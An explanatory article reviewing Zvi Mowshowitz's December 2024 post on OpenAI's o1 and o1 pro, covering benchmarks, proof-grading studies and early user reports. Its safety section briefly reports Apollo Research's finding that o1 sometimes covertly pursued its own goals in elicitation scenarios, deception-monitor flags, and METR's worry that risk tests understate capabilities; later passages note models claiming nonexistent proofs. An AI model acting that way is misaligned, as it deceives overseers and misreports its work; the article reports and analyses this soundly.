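# Zvi Mowshowitz's "o1 Turns Pro": the December 2024 Review of OpenAI's o1 and ChatGPT Pro

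## The post and the models it reviews

*o1 Turns Pro* is a December 2024 blog post in which the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, and o1 pro mode, a slower and more expensive version of it. The AI company OpenAI had just released both. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter of AI news, and on *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he described his job as "rogue journalist about AI". He collects public reactions to a new model, many of them from Twitter, quotes them at length, and puts his own comments in between, so readers have to distinguish the opinions he reports from his own.

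The post came out on about 10 December. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Pro, the subscription that includes pro mode, on 5 December, and Metz (2024) covered the launch that day in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024) gives the same date for the full o1, so Mowshowitz was working from about five days of public use. OpenAI announced a successor, o3, on 20 December, ten days after the post. *OpenAI December Release Notes* (2024), one user's diary of the launches, lists o3 as the last of twelve days of announcements that began with o1.

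### Reasoning models and test-time compute

An ordinary language model starts answering immediately, one token (a piece of text, often part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before it writes the answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of 12 September, credits this ability to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes it more likely to reuse approaches that succeeded. OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought and shows users a model-written summary.

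A longer chain of thought uses more test-time compute, which is the computing a model does while answering a question rather than during training. OpenAI's September charts show o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rising smoothly with both training and test-time compute. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. The commercial idea behind pro mode is roughly that a company can take a model it already has, spend more on every answer, and charge the people who want better answers.

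By December there were three versions of o1. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version that accepted only text, in September. Mowshowitz, like many others, had concluded that it wasn't worth using in most cases. The September announcement also gave scores for a stronger, unreleased model called simply o1, and some of the figures people cited for o1 in December come from that announcement. The full o1, released on 5 December, accepts images as well as text and answers faster because its reasoning is more concise. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's own tests, in which it made 34% fewer major errors than o1-preview on difficult real-world questions.

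OpenAI did not disclose how the third version, o1 pro mode, works. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* calls it a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder", and mentions that answers take long enough for ChatGPT to show a progress bar and send a notification when one is ready. *Higher Reasoning*, a news item on the launch, adds only that pro mode processes more tokens for each answer. Those tokens could go into one very long chain of thought, or into many separate chains with some procedure for choosing among the answers. OpenAI had tried the second approach with o1, and its September announcement reports results from having the model answer each exam problem 1,000 times and ranking the answers with a scoring program. OpenAI did not say in the launch statement whether pro mode does anything similar.

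A model's test score also depends on whether it is graded on one answer or on a vote among several. Suppose the right answer is 12 and a model's five attempts give 12, 7, 12, 30 and 9. Its single-attempt accuracy (often written pass@1) is 40%, but it gets full marks under a majority vote because 12 is its most frequent answer. If the five answers were instead 12, 12, 7, 7 and 7, single-attempt accuracy would still be 40%, but the vote would go to 7 and the model would get nothing. Voting therefore helps when the model's wrong answers vary, but it hurts when the model keeps repeating the same one. Over a whole exam it usually helps. In September OpenAI put o1 at 74% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem, and at 83% with a vote among 64. A user who asks a question once should expect performance closer to the 74%.

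### What Mowshowitz concluded

Mowshowitz calls o1 and o1 pro "large improvements over o1-preview", especially in difficult or extensive coding, mathematics, science, logic and fact recall. He thinks people who do that sort of work should probably pay for ChatGPT Pro, and that everyone else can perhaps do without it.

The reason the list looks as it does appears in the post's exchange about whether o1 can reason about politically controversial questions. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, explains there that developers know how to train reasoning only on tasks with an objectively right answer, such as calculations and puzzles. For other tasks, they can train a model to imitate people or win their approval. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy adds that the hope is that reasoning learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other fields. Mowshowitz thought it had carried over to some extent,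 but that models like o1 mostly don't "do their core thing" where no definitive answers were available in training. OpenAI's data from September fit this. When human raters compared unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks mainly about language.

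Fact recall is the odd item on the list. Mowshowitz himself wondered why extra reasoning should help a model remember things, and left it as a possible "clue" to something he couldn't identify. OpenAI's tests offer modest support for including it. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o1 got 47% right, compared with 42% for o1-preview, and the rate of invented answers didn't change.

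The conditions mostly concern what o1 couldn't access. In December 2024, neither o1 nor o1 pro could browse the web or connect to a code editor, so programmers had to paste files into a chat window and paste the results back. Mowshowitz thought that putting o1 in the editor would be "ten times better". For ordinary questions, he expected to keep using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet by default wherever it was smart enough, or else to ask both models. For coding, he favoured Sonnet for small adjustments and clean code, and o1 pro for large self-contained problems or bugs that Sonnet kept failing to fix. He emphasized those bugs because, in his experience, stubborn problems take up most of a programmer's time.

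All this rests on the post's Rule One, which is that for practical purposes "evals are negative selection, you need to try it out." Evals, or evaluations, are standard tests, and negative selection means a filter that can only remove candidates. A programmer can rule out a model that does badly on a coding test, but one that does well may still be too slow, write code that nobody can maintain, or be good at problems the programmer never has. The rule seems sensible, but the rest of the post is slightly at odds with it. The post opens by citing big jumps in test scores, and Mowshowitz reports hardly any hands-on use of his own, relying instead on other people's. He says he had spent the whole day reading and writing, had "used almost no queries", and had no time just then to code.

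One of the two people Mowshowitz quotes in support of Rule One is roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who advises readers to try o1 and "mostly ignore evaluations and such". Roon went on to say, in a part Mowshowitz doesn't quote, that some of o1's evaluation results were low because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model. Mowshowitz discussed this a few days later. It complicates Rule One, because a bad score can rule out a model only if the testers used that version of it.

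### The safety tests that the post set aside

*o1 Turns Pro* is about capabilities only. Under the heading "Safety Third", it lists four short points and links to the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. Two of the points are ratings. In the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) rates the model Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The scale is Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model rated Medium or below once safety measures are in place, so o1 qualified. The biological part of the rating reflects the finding that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not give a novice the necessary laboratory skills. The list also mentions Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found that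 o1 sometimes covertly pursued its own goals in scenarios designed to elicit that behaviour. Mowshowitz called this finding "centrally unsurprising".

On 13 December Mowshowitz returned to the subject in a much angrier post, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. It starts from a puzzle that others had also noticed: on many of OpenAI's own tests o1 did no better than o1-preview, and on some it did worse. In a set of hacking exercises, for example, o1 solved 13% of the university-level problems, against 25% for o1-preview. Yet users had spent a week saying how much stronger o1 was. Mowshowitz had already written a draft saying he did not believe the numbers when he came across roon's explanation. According to roon, OpenAI had run the tests on an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the model from before training was finished, and that checkpoint "does not follow instructions as well". Roon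 said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

The explanation is plausible. The system card gives much the same reason for the hacking scores, attributing the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. The reasons given for not rerunning the tests were that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write these documents more often, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse, because certifying a weaker model doesn't certify a stronger one, and as far as he could tell nobody had tested o1 pro at all. He sent OpenAI his questions and a draft on 11 December and had received no substantive reply when he published.

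Mowshowitz does overstate how little OpenAI disclosed. The system card describes the model in its main risk tests as "near-final" and warns that scores for the released version may vary, though it doesn't say that the difference could be large. The card also reports that a monitoring program flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive, but the roughly 100,000 responses in that study came from o1-preview. In this respect, his title fits better than he seems to have noticed.

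The result that worried Mowshowitz most came from METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. METR tested o1 on computer tasks that each take many steps, using scaffolding, the software that passes a model instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffolding, partly by having o1 choose among six options at every step, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours for each task. METR judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as using the tools wrongly rather than by the difficulty of the task. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

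Mowshowitz's objection starts from that 70%. Suppose o1 failed half of its attempts. Spurious failures would then account for 35% of all attempts, and if half of those were repaired and then succeeded, the success rate would rise from 50% to about 67% without any change to the model. He expected o1, and o1 pro even more, to do "a lot better than 2 hours" after some basic repairs, plausibly four hours or more. A model's success on a test shows that it can do at least that much, whereas a decision to release it as safe depends on the most it could do. OpenAI says in the system card that its risk tests are a lower bound, and METR likewise did not regard its figure as a good upper bound. Mowshowitz feared that a company working this way in good faith could one day release a model with High capabilities under a lower rating.

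I find it hard to see what is wrong with that argument, although two of the details around it need correcting.

According to the system card, METR also had an earlier checkpoint, not the final o1 as Mowshowitz assumed from the strength of the result. If anything this helps his case, since the released model was probably stronger. He also took the result to mean that o1 could handle twice as much human working time as Claude Sonnet, but the comparison is uneven because o1 had the adapted scaffolding and Sonnet had the simple one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its fuller report on o1 to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the release.

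Mowshowitz had hoped that at least the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes had tested the released model, but they tested an early version. Their staff had to work around faults in how it called tools and formatted its output, and they make no claims about any other version (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This early o1 still solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best of the models they compared it with. On the easier of the British institute's own hacking tasks it did worse, at 79% against 90%. Because the results were so sensitive to the version and the scaffolding, a Low rating for cybersecurity gave less assurance than it appeared to.

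The guess of four hours is hard to check because METR later adopted a different measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* puts the leading model in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes by that measure.

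## Test scores and graded mathematics

The benchmark gains that Mowshowitz calls "big" were large in mathematics, but the science gains were small enough that luck could explain part of them. The table gives each o1 version's score on three tests, with one attempt per question on AIME and GPQA.

| Test | What it asks | o1-preview | o1 | o1 pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School contest mathematics; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 44.6% | 78% | 86% |
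| Codeforces | Programs that solve contest puzzles; the score is a percentile among human competitors | 62nd | 89th | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level | 73.3% | 75.7% | 79% |

The o1-preview AIME score and both Codeforces figures come from OpenAI's September announcement, and the December AIME scores come from *Higher Reasoning*. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of its test code and results, lists the GPQA scores for o1-preview and o1. Mowshowitz got o1 pro's 79% from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. OpenAI gave o1 pro's Codeforces result only in a chart, but *Higher Reasoning* describes pro mode as only slightly better than o1 when each model has a single attempt.

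On AIME, o1 scored 33 points higher than o1-preview. Most of that gain was already in OpenAI's September table, where the unreleased o1 had 74%, so the main change in December was that customers could use the model. Pro mode's further 8 points are harder to interpret because the two AIME papers set each year have only 30 problems in total. A model that solves 78% of such problems in the long run will typically score 7 or 8 points above or below that on any particular 30.

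GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the typical error is about 3 points (the square root of 0.76 × 0.24 / 198 is 0.03). The steps from 73.3% to 75.7% and then to 79% are about that size. Some of the error cancels when models answer the same questions, so the trend may well be real. However, OpenAI's September score for o1 was 77.3%, higher than the 75.7% it listed later. Scores also differed widely between subjects. In September o1 got 93% on physics and only 65% on chemistry, so there was plenty of room for improvement outside physics.

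### Four attempts out of four

OpenAI's main claim for pro mode was that it is more reliable, and it used a stricter score to show this. Under 4/4 reliability, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. On Codeforces, where contestants can submit several solutions, OpenAI had the model write four programs and submitted the worst.

If o1 had a 78% chance of solving each AIME problem and its attempts were independent, it would get all four attempts right on 0.78⁴, or 37%, of the problems. It actually did so on 67%. For o1 pro, the same calculation gives 55%, and the actual figure was 80%.

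The gap arises because the errors cluster on particular problems. If the single-attempt and four-attempt scores describe the same runs, o1 solved about two thirds of the problems every time and succeeded in roughly one attempt out of three on the rest. On the same assumption, o1 pro solved four fifths every time and succeeded in 30% of attempts on the rest. Pro mode apparently solved some of the problems consistently that o1 solved only sometimes, but it was about as unreliable as o1 on those that remained.

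Majority voting would produce this pattern. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) repeats a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro runs several attempts in parallel and returns the most common answer, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. If o1 solves a problem 70% of the time, it will get four out of four attempts right only 24% of the time. If each of the four answers is instead the winner of a vote among nine attempts, the correct answer has a majority about 90% of the time, and all four are right about 66% of the time. On a problem where o1 makes the same mistake in most attempts, voting makes it give the wrong answer more consistently.

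A later exam shows the clusters in more detail. MathArena gave o1 each of the 15 problems on the first 2025 AIME paper four times, and Lemmata (2025) examined the solutions. o1 struggled mostly with the last few problems. It made one mistake on problem 13, where it overlooked a case in a counting argument, and it never properly solved problems 14 or 15. On problem 15 it tended to try to prove the false claim that three numbers must all be divisible by 9, so further attempts would mostly have failed the same way. The models did about as well on the 2025 paper as on the 2024 one, which makes it less likely that o1's AIME scores came from having seen the problems in training.

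For someone using o1, this means that getting the same answer twice is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Where the post's other numbers came from

*o1 Turns Pro* also reports a score of 83% for o1 on AIME 2024, which matches OpenAI's majority-vote score from September. O1 pro's 86% is for one attempt at each problem, so comparing the two scores understates the improvement from pro mode.

Mowshowitz writes that Vellum, a company that sells tools for building and testing AI applications, "verifies" three more scores: 94.8% on MATH (competition problems), 92.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and 92.4% on HumanEval (short Python programs). All three match numbers that OpenAI had published, though not always for o1. The MATH score is OpenAI's September figure for o1. For MMLU, OpenAI's September table lists 92.3% for o1-preview and 90.8% for o1, while *simple-evals* lists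 90.8% for o1-preview and 91.8% for o1. OpenAI may have swapped two entries in September, in which case the 92.3% was o1's score. For HumanEval, *simple-evals* lists 92.4% for both o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and no score for o1.

Vellum may have run its own tests, but the match is a reason not to count these scores as independent confirmation. Not all of them are the "big jumps" the post describes. The MATH score is a big jump, since o1-preview had 85.5% and GPT-4o 60.3%, but the HumanEval score of 92.4% is barely above the 92.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had.

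Vellum later published a small test of its own, using the 17 December version of o1. On 13 hard mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, o1 and GPT-4o did equally well, and Sonnet got 39%. On 16 verbal riddles, o1 scored 60%, about the same as GPT-4o, and declined to answer one. In judging whether each of 100 customer-support tickets had been resolved, Sonnet got 76 right, GPT-4o 74 and o1 73. Vellum also found o1 about 30 times slower than GPT-4o, and recommended GPT-4o for most purposes.

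With 13 or 16 questions, one lucky answer moves a score by 6 to 8 points, so we can't conclude much from the first two results. Still, the setup should have favoured o1 on the SAT questions, because Vellum told the models to output only the answer. That stops GPT-4o from working through the problem on the page but leaves o1 free to do so in its hidden chain of thought. The models also made different kinds of errors on the tickets, which the scores don't show. Of the 56 resolved tickets, o1 recognised 46 and GPT-4o only 36, but o1 also wrongly marked 17 open tickets as resolved, compared with 6 for GPT-4o. None of this contradicts Mowshowitz, who recommended o1 mainly for hard problems.

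### Proofs

AIME and GPQA share a weakness because both are graded only on the final answer. Lemmata noticed that o1 once got problem 14 on the 2025 AIME right through completely wrong reasoning. Mathematicians usually need the argument as well, and several people tried o1 on exams that award marks for it.

The Putnam is a six-hour exam for university students in the United States, Canada and Mexico, with twelve problems worth ten points each. The 2024 exam was on 7 December, two days after o1's release. One entrant, Jason Li, gave the questions to o1 afterwards and thought it had earned at least 60 of the 120 points, which he estimated would place it in roughly the top 2%. According to the *Announcement of Winners* from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the exam, 60 points ranked 45th among 3,988 participants, close to the top 1%, so if Li's marking was right, o1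 placed higher than he estimated. The best score was 90, and the median was 2.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who helped create the MATH and MMLU tests, then offered to run the problems through o1 pro and posted its solutions. People who work with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, began criticizing the solutions in detail in a forum thread, Rute's *Putnam 2024* (2024).

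Joseph Myers found a gap in o1 pro's solution to A1, the easiest problem on the paper for strong students. The problem concerns the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ in positive whole numbers, and part of the task is to show that it has no solution when n is 2. o1 pro used descent, a standard method that shows any solution leads to a smaller solution of the same equation, and so on forever, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. But halving a and b gives 2a² + 3b² = c², with c² in place of 4c², so the argument can't simply repeat. Myers pointed out that the proof needs a further step, looking at remainders after division by 8. He still thought the attempt was much better than what he had seen older versions of ChatGPT do with olympiad problems.

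The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at o1 pro's answers to two harder problems and was less impressed. In one, o1 pro noticed a square root in a formula, guessed from it that a sequence followed a simple rule, and got every value wrong from the third onwards. In the other, which asked for all the primes with a certain property, it found that 7 worked, said that larger primes seemed unlikely to, and answered 7. Buzzard guessed that this would earn at most one point out of ten, even if the answer was right.

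Mowshowitz acknowledged that responses to Hendrycks's solutions were "less impressed" and wrote that there was "some mismatch somewhere", adding that Hendrycks suspected his own prompt was the cause. Hendrycks tried again with a prompt that identified the questions as Putnam problems and stressed rigour. The model thought for longer, but Rute concluded from one reader's scoring of both sets that the new prompt had helped "a little but not much".

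The way examiners mark the Putnam probably accounts for more of the mismatch. According to MAA's table of marks for the top 504 entrants, graders gave nobody a 4 or a 5 on any problem, and they gave a 6 only twice. A nearly complete proof gets 8 or more, and anything less complete usually gets 3 or less. Someone who gives half marks for a correct answer with a sketchy argument will therefore reach a far higher total than the official graders. Li did not post o1's answers, so nobody could check his estimate. Chance may also have contributed, since a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

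In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models more carefully, using the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The models received the problems within hours of their release, before solutions could have entered any training data. OpenAI had said in September that o1's best AIME result, with 1,000 attempts per problem, would qualify it for this contest. Each model had to write complete proofs and attempted every problem four times. The four judges had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked each solution out of 7, using a scheme prepared in advance and without knowing which model had written the o1 pro solutions.

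o1 pro scored an average of 1.2 points out of 42, and none of its 24 attempts earned full marks. Ten other models eventually took the same test, and o1 pro was statistically indistinguishable from most of them, including some far cheaper to run.

The errors resemble the ones Buzzard found. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, or they called the crucial step trivial. They also tended to repeat a wrong strategy in all four attempts. The judges thought o1 pro wrote clearly, which makes its wrong proofs harder to spot. Olympiad contestants generally know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had.

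Petrov and colleagues also had AI models grade the proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The o1 pro proofs that had earned 1.2 points from human judges got 12.8 from o4-mini, 19.3 from o3-mini and 21.0 from Claude 3.7. A user in early 2025 who asked another model to check o1 pro's proof would have had little reason to trust its approval.

The result is roughly what one would expect from Schulman's account of the training. If developers can reward only answers that a program can check, training does little to teach a model the difference between a proof and a plausible route to the right number. Mowshowitz's praise for o1's mathematics holds up for problems with checkable answers but was too generous for proofs, although the USAMO is an extreme test and the flaws in the Putnam solutions could at least sometimes be repaired.

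### What overtook these scores

The o3 results of 20 December were far better than o1's. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids that most people find easy, Interconnects lists 32% for o1 and about 50% for o1 pro. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% for o3, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained that o3 on some of the public puzzles, and it released a different version in April 2025. In programming, o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2727, around the top 200 human competitors, compared with 1673 for o1 in September. The Codeforces figure for o3 comes from a vote among an undisclosed number of attempts, so the two ratings aren't strictly comparable. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems published that November, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25%.

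These were still tests of final answers. On the USAMO proofs, the version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored 9.1 out of 42, much better than o1 pro but still poor. Models then got better at proofs very quickly. In July 2025, Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* reported that models from the two companies had each earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports that DeepseekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90.

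A year after Hendrycks's experiment, AI systems took the next Putnam while the problems were still new. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes a system that solved all twelve problems with proofs checked in Lean, eight of them within the exam's time limit. *LEAP* (2026) lists two more systems that solved all twelve. MathArena's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the official graders gave 86%, or about 103 points, to a DeepSeek model writing ordinary prose. Only two of the 4,329 participants did better, according to MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026). MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* gives the average human score as about 10.

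By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USAMO and 97% on AIME, but models still claimed to have proofs that didn't exist. When *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models to prove false statements adapted from recent research papers, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time. The next best model managed 38%, and many scored below 20%. In late 2026, school and university contests can no longer separate the strongest systems, which are now solving open problems in research mathematics.

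## What early users reported

Mowshowitz bases his verdict on about twenty people he quotes, mostly programmers who posted in the first days after the launch. He sums up their reactions to o1 as "almost universally positive" and professionals' reactions to o1 pro as "very, very positive".

### Code

The most striking claim came from a user called William, who wrote that o1 pro had managed "an incredibly complicated and painful rewrite of a file" that no other model had come close to. William had been giving this file to each new leading model, so his report is closer to an experiment than most of the others, with one task, several models and a clear outcome. But he had kept using the file because every model failed on it, and people with similar test problems that o1 pro couldn't solve had less reason to post. Sully, another programmer, gave o1 pro a complicated codebase and its documentation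 and asked it to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). He called it probably the best coding model he had used and thought the difference between Claude, Google's Gemini, o1 and o1 pro was "night and day".

Reports about o1 without pro mode were calmer. One user debugging a card game found that o1 usually diagnosed a bug on the first try if it had enough context, and was much better at this than Claude. For Hailey Collet, o1 completed several tasks that o1-preview had failed. She also got it to optimise some difficult machine-learning code, but that was "a fight", and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had done the same job on the first try.

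Two of the people Mowshowitz cites had reservations. TPIronside thought Claude Sonnet wrote cleaner code, while o1 was better at avoiding subtle errors and working with obscure libraries. Kakachia777 compared o1 pro with Sonnet and preferred Sonnet for coding because its code was easier to maintain. They found o1 pro somewhat better at deep reasoning, though by less than others claimed, and recommended it only for specialised work at doctoral level. None of this contradicts William, who was reporting whether a job got done at all, while Kakachia777 was considering how easily someone could read and change the code months later.

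Mowshowitz's advice to use Sonnet for small edits and o1 pro for difficult problems combines these reports. It works mostly because moving text around takes time and effort. One user, gallabytes, who was used to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, asked whether people using o1 were really copying everything in and out of a chat window, and they were. Collecting the files takes about as long for a one-line change as for a long rewrite, so the delay matters mainly for small changes. Copying also interrupts the programmer's train of thought, which is why McKay Wrigley, a coder whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, kept using Sonnet as well. Wrigley gave o1 pro the main task, which it often completed in one step, and then made further small changes with Sonnet inside Cursor.

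Sully went further and argued that the difficulty was now getting o1 pro the right data, rather than whether it could do a task. That is optimistic, but test scores do miss this difficulty, because exam questions include all the information needed to answer them. Part of the problem soon eased, as Mowshowitz noted about a week later in *AI #95* that o1 was now in the API and could be added to Cursor and other editors.

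### Reliability

Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, made a fairly sceptical remark that may be the most useful in the post. He found that o1 pro rarely solved a problem that o1 couldn't solve at all. His impression was that pro mode mostly took tasks on which o1 succeeded about half the time and raised the success rate to 90%. A model that succeeds 50% of the time has a 6% chance of getting four independent attempts all right, compared with 66% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Goodside's percentages are impressions, but they fit the pattern in OpenAI's 4/4 reliability scores, where pro mode mainly made o1 consistent on problems it already solved sometimes.

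How much that helps depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. A programmer can run the code and, if it fails, ask o1 again. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 88%, almost as good as a single attempt by o1 pro. The real figure would often be lower because mistakes tend to cluster on particular problems, but retrying still makes up part of the difference. For someone who asks a legal or medical question and can't judge the reply, retrying only produces more answers, with no way to tell which is right. On Goodside's account, pro mode should therefore be most useful to people who are least able to check its answers.

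### Facts

Tyler Cowen, an economist, reported that "the rate of hallucination is much lower" with the full o1. A user called Wolf of Walgreens found o1 pro incredibly useful for recalling facts but disappointing for mathematics, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from its training. Steve Sokolowski thought o1 pro was so far ahead in legal research that people could use it to run court cases without a lawyer. OpenAI said outside experts had found pro mode's answers more accurate and complete, especially in data science, programming and case law analysis, but it published no numbers to support this.

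SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows almost no such improvement. OpenAI's *simple-evals* table gives 42.6% for o1 and 42.4% for o1-preview. o1 did somewhat better in the system card, but it still invented answers as often as o1-preview. Mowshowitz noticed the conflict and wrote that o1 had not beaten o1-preview on the hallucination tests.

Both could be right, because the test questions and the users' questions were different. A SimpleQA question is about one isolated fact. If the model never learned that fact, it has nothing to reason from, and a longer chain of thought just gives it more time to guess. Cowen was asking about economics, where an answer makes many connected claims and a false one may contradict something else the model has learned. OpenAI's own finding of 34% fewer major errors on difficult real-world questions fits this explanation. So does software developer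 Ben Hylak's observation that Claude often confused the syntax of specialised database languages with that of a more common one, while o1 got it right. Some of the praise may also reflect what people had used before, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28.9% on SimpleQA. But the test counts a refusal to answer as a miss, which makes scores harder to compare, and the gap with Claude can't explain Cowen's report if he was comparing o1 with o1-preview. The table also leaves out o1 pro, the version that Wolf of Walgreens had praised.

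Mowshowitz had wondered why thinking for longer should improve memory. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that carries his posts, found this unsurprising because a model that checks its own work as it goes should make fewer factual errors. The commenter said that existing models, when asked to criticise an answer, could already detect whether it contained a mistake about 80% of the time and could fix it somewhat less often.

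This is plausible for long answers but doesn't seem to hold for isolated facts. If o1 had caught most of its errors on SimpleQA, it should at least have admitted ignorance more often and invented answers less often. Later entries in the same table are stronger evidence. In OpenAI's tests, o3 scored 49.4% at both low and medium reasoning effort and 48.6% at high. The small reasoning model o1-mini got only 7.6%, while GPT-4.5, a very large model that answers without a long chain of thought, got 62.5%. Recall of such facts seems to depend on how much a model absorbed in training, and hardly at all on how long it thinks.

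### Whether reasoning carries over

Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, wanted o1 to reason about controversial questions from first principles, and complained that it defaulted to the consensus and treated everything else as a conspiracy theory. Mowshowitz didn't see why Masad had expected anything different, since OpenAI hadn't trained the model to do that and the consensus is usually reliable on such questions. He suspected that better prompting would get more out of it, and Masad did get somewhat more interesting answers by having it weigh evidence in terms of probabilities.

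John Schulman replied to the complaint by saying that developers could train reasoning only where an objectively right answer exists, which raised a question about the whole training method. Andrej Karpathy called the degree to which such skills carry over to other fields "a large weight on timelines", meaning forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work. If the skills carry over well, developers can keep training on problems that a program can grade, which they can produce in huge numbers. If not, developers need a separate way to tell good work from bad in every other field, and nobody has a quick one for business strategy or philosophy.

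Mowshowitz's answer was "it transfers some", and the testimonials add little evidence. One user was surprised that o1 had improved at optimising characters for role-playing games, which she hadn't expected OpenAI to train it for. But choosing a character's abilities to maximise a number is close to a mathematics problem. A LessWrong reader offered another explanation of Masad's experience, that the reasoning does carry over but developers then train it out because human raters dislike the resulting answers. Masad's examples fit both explanations, since the model would repeat the consensus either way.

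A later controlled experiment helps separate some of these possibilities. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small language model with the same learning algorithm and the same number of prompts, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program marking its final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with its replies scored by a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. The two scored almost the same on a mathematics test, at 79.8% and 79.2% respectively, up from 71.6% before this training. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the original model won 4.3% of the time, the mathematics copy 29.9% and the conversation copy 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems,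 from a range of subjects, still won only 30.3%.

Training on checkable answers did carry over, but the gains were much smaller than those from direct training, roughly as Mowshowitz guessed. This is a limited test of his guess, because some of the rise from 4.3% may come from a raw model learning to give an orderly reply at all. Pleasing a judge is also closer to Schulman's "maximize human approval" than to the independent reasoning that Masad wanted.

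The most capable models show a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR found in November 2026 that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

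### How far to trust the reports

The users Mowshowitz quotes were self-selected. They were mostly enthusiasts who followed each new model closely, many had just paid for this one, and nobody compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Mowshowitz recognizes some of this. He introduces Wrigley as "always the most impressed person", and he dismisses as obvious nonsense o1 pro's attempt to unify general relativity with quantum mechanics, which had delighted the user who requested it. He is less careful with a commenter called T-Rex MD, who claimed to have cut years of medical research to five days with o1-preview and then to five or six hours with o1 pro. Mowshowitz includes this as an example of reports that o1 pro is "scary good", but readers can't tell from the post what the research was or whether the results were correct.

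Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported that o1 pro had unlocked great new ideas for his cancer therapy project. The post doesn't mention that OpenAI's launch statement names him among the first recipients of ten free ChatGPT Pro grants for medical researchers. The grant is no reason to think he was insincere, and he was well qualified to judge the ideas, but readers should have been told that he was getting for free what other users paid $200 a month for. It also takes much more work to turn an exciting idea into a therapy that works.

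The post missed some disappointed users. Hylak (2025), in *o1 isn’t a chat model (and that’s the point)*, recalls subscribing as soon as OpenAI announced pro mode and concluding after a day of earnest attempts that it was "garbage". Each time he asked a question, he waited five minutes and got a long, self-contradictory answer, with diagrams and lists he hadn't asked for. He said so on Twitter, and a lot of people agreed. Then he talked to users who strongly disagreed, and he decided he had been using it wrongly.

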